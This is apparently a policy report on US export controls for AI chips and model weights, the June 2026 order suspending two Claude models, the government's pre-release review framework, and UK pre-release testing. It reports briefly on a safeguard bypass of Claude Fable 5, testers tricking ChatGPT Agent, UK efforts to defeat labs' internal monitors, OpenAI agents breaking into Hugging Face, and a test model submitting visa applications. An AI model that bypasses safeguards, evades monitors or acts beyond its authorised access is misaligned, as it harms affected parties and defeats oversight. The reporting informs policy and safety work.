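The rule applies to more than direct rental. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation also covers a data centre whose customer is outside the restricted countries but trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. In such cases the rule could affect hosted access to a model, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict. Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those that rank videos on a social media site, are exempt if someone files a report with BIS.

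BIS has also added a licence requirement for exports of the specified chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates face a similar requirement, with an exception for deals involving only approved organisations.

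ECCN 4E091 was meant to stop a finished model from leaving the country, while the chip controls are meant to stop a rival from training its own model or running one on a large scale. A Chinese company that obtained stolen American weights could still run them on chips it already had, but it would now find it harder to rent enough additional computing power to serve many users.

### Would a control on weights have worked?

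Counting operations lets a developer tell early whether it will need a licence, because it sets its computing budget before training begins. It also avoids arguments with the government over whether a particular test result shows that a model is dangerous. BIS cited research showing that a model with a given architecture generally performs better when trained with more computing power.

But architectures and training methods change. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had private techniques that let them get more ability out of the same computing power. A model just below the threshold could therefore be more capable than one just above it. Counting training operations also doesn't measure what the model learned. BIS worried that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help people make weapons, but training a small specialist model might take far fewer than 10²⁶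 operations.

This measure also doesn't account for safeguards. A lab's helpful-only model takes roughly as many operations to train as the guarded version it sells to the public, but it is much more dangerous in the wrong hands. Computing power is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a poor way to judge how dangerous each one is. BIS called it a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures.

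BIS was strict mainly because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak, like LLaMA's, could be permanent. That reasoning supports examining every transfer and refusing most of them.

Export controls on model weights are hard to enforce because customs officers can open a crate of chips but can't inspect every encrypted file that leaves the country. A licence requirement works on companies that obey the law or fear its penalties, but most labs already kept their best weights to themselves for commercial reasons. It does little to stop spies and criminals, who would steal the weights without applying for a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule set security standards for some weights stored abroad, which might have made theft harder there. It gave no comparable protection to weights on a server in California, which would still have depended mainly on the lab's own defences.

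BIS had reasons for not controlling open models. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Publishing weights also helps small companies and lets independent researchers study a model's risks and develop defences. BIS decided these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, but promised to keep monitoring them.

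Under the exemption, however, a company could publish a powerful model's weights for everyone, including hostile governments, without a licence. To send the same weights to one trusted customer in Brazil, it would need a licence and would probably not get it. This was probably not a large loophole in practice, because few labs would give away an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence. But the rule could not have stopped a developer from publishing its weights, which is the most complete form of transfer.

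The exemption also tied US controls to decisions made abroad. The Note 2 number depended on the best published model from any country, and Chinese developers have since released many strong open-weight models. Each advance by an open developer would have freed more closed American models from control. This made sense if the open model was as useful to an attacker as the closed one. But the comparison rested on "widely used benchmarks", and an open model with a good average score could still be much worse than a closed one at specific tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

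Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects and a company needs thousands of them. Even so, the AI Diffusion Rule cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. Remote use is harder to detect than a purchase because the chips can stay in an approved building while the customer changes. BIS had begun to address this before November. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

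Under the November rule, an exporter must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies after the chips arrive also needs permission. According to the National Law Review (2026), centres that already served such companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect (by mid-February 2027) to continue.

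These checks depend heavily on records that foreign operators keep. A customer could hide its ownership or rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unrelated companies. Splitting the work this way is inconvenient for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but less so for running many copies of a finished model.

BIS may also face a challenge in court. It had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its power over cloud computing, but the bill had not passed. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to impose every part of the rule without that act. The agency is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

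## What happened when the US cut off two Claude models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers in response to a US Commerce Department order to keep them from foreign nationals. Access came back in stages.

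| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | Glasswing partners |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| July 1 | The public, with an added safeguard | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed others |

### From launch to shutdown

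According to a source close to Anthropic, the company told the government several times that it was about to release Fable, and officials did not object (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

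The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

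Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, although the export regulations do not count US permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

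### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company already kept its products out of China, but blocking a country only requires an estimate of where a user is. Under the order, Anthropic could serve an American accountant in Chicago but not her French colleague, even if they had the same employer and internet connection.

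Business customers made this harder. When their tools pass requests to the models, Anthropic may see only the customer's account and not the person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warned that the order could apply to any tool of this kind, including automated agents and software that companies had built for their own staff.

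Mythos 5 had far fewer customers, and Anthropic knew which organisations they were. But those organisations also employ foreigners, so a list of approved American companies would not have been enough unless the government exempted their foreign staff, which it did two weeks later.

Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. An outage for every American customer puts more pressure on the government than an outage for foreigners. But Anthropic had only a few hours' notice and faced the threat of prosecution, so it is hard to see how it could have kept Fable open to the public without breaking the order.

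### How access came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to these organisations, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. This made the order much easier to follow, because Anthropic could check a customer's name against a list instead of finding out each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed offline.

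On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The withdrawal letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

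The public could use Fable again the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos. The law no longer required a licence, but Anthropic was still coordinating the model's expansion with the government. In late July, Mondaq still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence for something it could otherwise export without one. BIS does not publish these letters. It used one in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. According to Mondaq, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's filing to investors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the tool is not new but the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented.

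Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers the letter cited. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert said Commerce had never used this section before.

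Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order covered foreigners from every country. A worldwide order could stop a Chinese agency from using an account in Singapore. But this order also cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

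Whichever power the government used, it also had to show that a foreigner who uses Fable receives an export. Fable's weights stay on the server, and users receive only its answers. Businesses understood three BIS advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, to mean that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Mayer Brown also takes the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

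To restrict access for foreigners inside the United States, the government had to rely on the idea of a deemed export, which requires the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The essay anticipates the government's answer, that users can distil a hosted model, and compares distillation to reverse engineering. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. This argument is persuasive about foreigners in the United States, such as a French accountant in Chicago, but it does not settle the case of users abroad, such as someone in Paris.

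The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, in which individual answers count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the argument about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled items they would help someone develop. Most of Fable's answers, such as help with an essay or a spreadsheet, would not qualify.

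The government's case is strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights, since the weights are probably technology under the regulations. It is weakest for ordinary customers, who were most affected. The order also went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not covered hosted access or most foreign employees of US companies. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it could survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

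### How serious was the bypass?

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said it had seen the bypass used to find a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a fuller account on June 30, it added that Fable had produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not given anyone Mythos's unusual abilities.

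The company also argued that Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin. Somebody who gets slightly past the classifiers therefore still has not reached anything dangerous. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding within this margin. It distinguishes such minor bypasses from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful task, and from universal ones. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She considered its contents normal defensive work and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with them.

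The administration was less reassured. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass as not serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the model behind the safeguards was the main concern, since a first bypass that produced nothing special might still lead somebody to a better one.

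Anthropic's comparison does not fully resolve this concern. It shows what Amazon's researchers got from Fable within days of its release, and a determined attacker might have got more in a month. But testers, including the US government, had found no universal bypass before the launch. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, later examined the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with the emergency on June 12.

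The bypass also does not explain why the order included Mythos 5. Its cybersecurity safeguards had already been lifted, so a way around Fable's safeguards did not make it more dangerous. Albergotti reported a second motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Officials had earlier objected to a South Korean telecommunications company on Anthropic's list of Mythos users because they suspected it had ties to China. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, writes that they considered export controls then but held off after Anthropic removed the company. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their talks about the June order. The second motive does fit how the government restored the two models, since it approved a list of users for Mythos and got a better safeguard for Fable.

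### What changed in the safeguards

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Claude somewhat less useful to customers, although in Anthropic's own tests other models could already do what the classifier blocks.

The company also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible bypasses and began creating a team to watch for serious reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it started work on a common way to score bypasses. The draft has four criteria:

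- how much more an attacker can do than with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. With the scale, Anthropic and the government could have argued on June 12 about something more specific than whether a bypass existed. They would still have had to decide how much weight to give abilities that nobody had yet unlocked.

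### The case for the order and the case against it

Sacks made the fullest public case for the order. He said that Anthropic had prioritized keeping a consumer product on sale over safety, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico report in which an unnamed White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A supporter of the order could add that attackers can share a working bypass within hours, while a new regulation usually takes months. A private letter also lets the government act without telling attackers what it knows.

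Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this power should come from a statute, with a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every current safeguard has some weakness. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

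Other critics were more concerned about secrecy and unequal treatment. Just Security's analysis pointed out that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a link to the company's earlier refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but Sacks denied any link. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The Indian Express that nobody knew how the government had chosen the organisations approved on June 26. He said this gave officials too much power and raised questions about the rule of law. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

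When speed matters, the government can reasonably issue an order before fully explaining it, and details of a working bypass should stay private for some time. But neither the urgency nor the need to protect those details justifies withholding the legal reasoning and the standard for future cases after the models have returned. Mondaq noted in late July that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

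R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises the more practical objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of chips. The June order doesn't illustrate this well, because Anthropic hosted both models and could cut off every customer within about five hours of receiving the letter. The government could not have done the same to an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

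### Courts and Congress

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a decision on whether using a hosted model is an export.

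On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

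Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of this in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to, because "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-offs from other departments. That explains the procedure for the letter but does not clearly answer the question about the separate process in the 2018 act.

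Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questioned how voluntary that process was after the action against Anthropic. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next lab cooperate. Kessler told him that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process.

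## How does the US government now review new models and choose who sees them first?

The process Kessler referred to comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before his administration cut off Fable and Mythos. Under the order, labs can volunteer to show the government their strongest models before release and to choose the first outside users together with officials. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but decided not to publish them, so most of what outsiders know comes from the order's text and people who attended meetings about the rules.

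### What the order set up

Trump began his second term by cancelling President Biden's order on AI safety. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the June order as part of a turn towards greater caution. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration wanted to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

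The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up the review. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps defend civilian government networks. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

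A lab finishing a model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA director decides it is, the lab gives the government access for up to 30 days. The lab then releases the model to "trusted partners", which it selected with the government's help, and later to the public.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often call this a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves. A lab that went through the whole process would therefore need a finished model more than a month before its public launch.

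The partners' early access is meant to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had much the same aim for Project Glasswing, but it chose the members itself.

The order does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval before release. The government still has its existing powers under other laws, including the export law it used on June 12.

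In July, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss dangerous models if major labs declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the reviewers had too little time. It also pointed out that the order provided no new money, and that because the tests measure only hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses could fall below the threshold.

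### What a lab hands over and what it gets back

The order provides for government "access" but doesn't define the term. It could mean a hosted connection, a helpful-only version, or a copy of the weights, and reviewers would learn very different things from each.

People who attended a White House meeting on August 4 told Axios that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the review, keeps the model in a high-security environment, and requires detailed logs of who uses it (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). These precautions would make sense for a copy of the weights, but they do not prove that labs hand one over. Labs may also face closer questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of their own attempts to break its safeguards. The Congressional Research Service worried that storing this information in government systems would create a new target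 for attackers.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers then see nearly the same model and safeguards that customers will get. But the lab has little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch, and its staff may already have been using the model for months.

In return, a lab learns whether its model is covered and may see the government's assessment, which officials share "as appropriate". The lab also helps choose the first users. It gets no promise that the government will leave the model alone afterwards. Anthropic reportedly told officials about Fable before launch and still received the June 12 order. That was before the framework existed, but the order gives labs no legal rights they could use against the government if it happened again.

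| Stage | What the lab does | What the government does | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | Asks whether its model is covered | The NSA director decides, using classified tests | The tests and the threshold |
| Review of up to 30 days | Gives access to the model | Several offices take part | Who has the final say, and what counts as failing |
| Early release | Gives the model to trusted partners | Helps choose the partners | The list, the criteria, and how long this stage lasts |
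| Public release | Launches the model | Requires no licence under the order | What happens if officials object |

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the final version with a larger group that also included Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were essentially working from memory. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

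The order makes the tests and the threshold classified, but not the framework. Asked about this, a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

According to Axios' sources, the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. In one source's summary, the government told companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. This may be enough for OpenAI, which can safely assume that its next flagship is covered. A smaller lab that is slightly behind has more reason to wonder whether its models are covered, and many such companies seemed likely to be left out. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

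It is also unclear what counts as failing. The classified threshold only determines which models the government reviews. The order does not explain what should happen if the reviewers then find something alarming. They could ask the lab to delay the launch or improve its safeguards, but if the lab refused, the government would have to use some other power.

The NSA director decides which models the framework covers, but the framework divides the review among various officials. In September, Axios' sources still did not know who would examine the models or how a lab should approach the government.

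The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them once they are released. A voluntary American review could have covered American developers of these models, though not Chinese ones. The case for reviewing a model before release is stronger when its weights will be public, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. As under the old export control on weights, a lab faces fewer demands from the government if it releases its model's weights publicly.

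### From the labs' lists to the government's

The government had begun to influence who used the strongest models before Trump signed the order. In April 2026, when about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, but the White House refused. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, cites concerns about security and computing capacity. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that more users could slow down the government's own work with the model, which the NSA was already using.

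Security and capacity are different reasons to keep a company out. Excluding a company with poor security protects everyone, because attackers might reach the model through it. A company excluded to save capacity may be safe, but its software stays unprotected for longer so that the government can have better service. The government was acting partly as a customer protecting its own access, which was awkward because the Pentagon had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The refusal did not last long, as Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members in June.

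Later that month the Commerce Department approved the list of more than 100 US institutions that could use Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also went at first only to approved customers. The government had earlier blocked additions to one company's list, and was now approving the early users of two competing labs' models. The executive order made this a regular arrangement, at least on paper, in which the lab and the government choose trusted partners together.

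Companies are eager to join the White House's AI whitelist, but the government has published neither the list nor any criteria for it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported widespread confusion about the list outside the administration.

A water company that wants to use Claude for security work can look up what evidence Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires. But if it wants to become a trusted partner, it does not know whether to ask a lab or the government, what evidence either would require, or whether approval for one lab's model would count for another's. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether foreign governments were eligible. That question became more important when Washington asked labs to hold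 models back from Britain.

There is a reasonable case for giving the government some part in the choice, because it may know things that a lab doesn't. For example, it may know that a little-known company runs software that many power stations depend on, or that an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. But the government could use this knowledge and still publish the general criteria.

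### CAISI becomes CAISSI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already examining unreleased models before the order. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to disclose the results publicly. In May 2026 the department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). JBizNews, a less established outlet, reported in *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological risks and models' ability to act on their own.

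CAISI had the agreements with the labs and a broader set of tests than the order called for, but the order left the decision about covered models to the NSA and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The two arrangements overlap, and the government has not publicly explained how they work together.

The centre is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its leadership has been unstable too. In April its new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

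Sometime before August, the centre stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why. A published assessment of Fable would let outsiders compare Kessler's account of the June 12 order with Anthropic's, since both rely on the centre's work.

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump decided to call AI "super intelligence". The change in who controls it matters more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official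 blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre could do more tests, but if it kept the results private, the public could not tell whether the White House had influenced them.

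### Reporting incidents

A review shortly before release does little about accidents that happen earlier. While OpenAI was testing its agents in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework, finished weeks later, had no procedure for telling the public about such incidents. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Congress has passed no comparable law, and existing state laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

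On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, after the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with him. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

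The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

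The planned system would inform officials but not necessarily the public. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a lab that reported late. It asked the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biology and the control of models.

On December 3 the administration met the companies that had signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to:

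- By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also announce how it will check that they do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for these internal controls. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

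These auditors will be able to look at problems that arise long before a model is ready for release. But the companies hire them, and the accord is voluntary. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned, in comments to the Associated Press, what role was left for government testers if labs were also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire others to do it.

### How much needs to be secret?

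The administration has a good reason to classify the tests, since labs could train on the questions and attackers could learn which skills most worry the government. It has given little reason for withholding the rest of the framework beyond saying that it has no duty to publish everything unclassified.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details should be secret. But he argues that the main purpose of testing is to give people an independent view of whether a lab's claims are sound, and that a hidden process cannot do this. He adds that when testing is secret, people may suspect political favouritism if a model passes, or political bias against the lab if the government blocks it, as happened with Fable. He wants the government to publish its definition of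 a covered model and the criteria for judging one.

Londoño says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than having none. This seems too strong, because if reviewers privately find a dangerous flaw and the lab fixes it before launch, the public is safer even if it never hears about the review. His argument works better as an objection to relying on the government's approval, since a hospital deciding whether to use a model learns nothing from a test whose standard and result are both secret.

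The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, is more concerned about mistakes. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The group proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, so they could check the work without making the tests public. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

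This would be a real improvement, but the centres work under Defense Department contracts, so they are more independent of the labs than of the government. The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money. Time may be the harder problem, because the whole review is supposed to take no more than 30 days.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, although Altman objects to the government picking customers. The company has an obvious commercial interest in picking its own, but testing a model is a separate job from choosing who gets it. Officials can't work out which banks should have a model first just from learning that it can break into a bank's network.

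The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The government could still keep sensitive names off a public list, but the water company would know what it had to show to qualify.

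## Which other governments may test models before release?

The US government can ask to see new models first because the leading labs are American. Other governments have to persuade the labs, and sometimes Washington, or pass a law that makes access a condition of selling in their market. Britain has relied on persuasion since 2023. The European Union has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

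### How Britain gets access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major labs. An ordinary customer could not have done some of the work AISI has published. In November 2025 it reported on the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that labs use to watch their models.

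The labs get expert testing in return. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, with reports exchanged quickly so that OpenAI could fix the flaws found. AISI's American counterpart also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By exploiting both flaws and tricking the model itself, the testers broke through about half the time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government press release, calls AISI's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

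When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI tested whether the model could find hidden text by exploiting weaknesses in a system, and whether it could carry out longer simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulated attack on a company. AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote an open letter to British business leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*.

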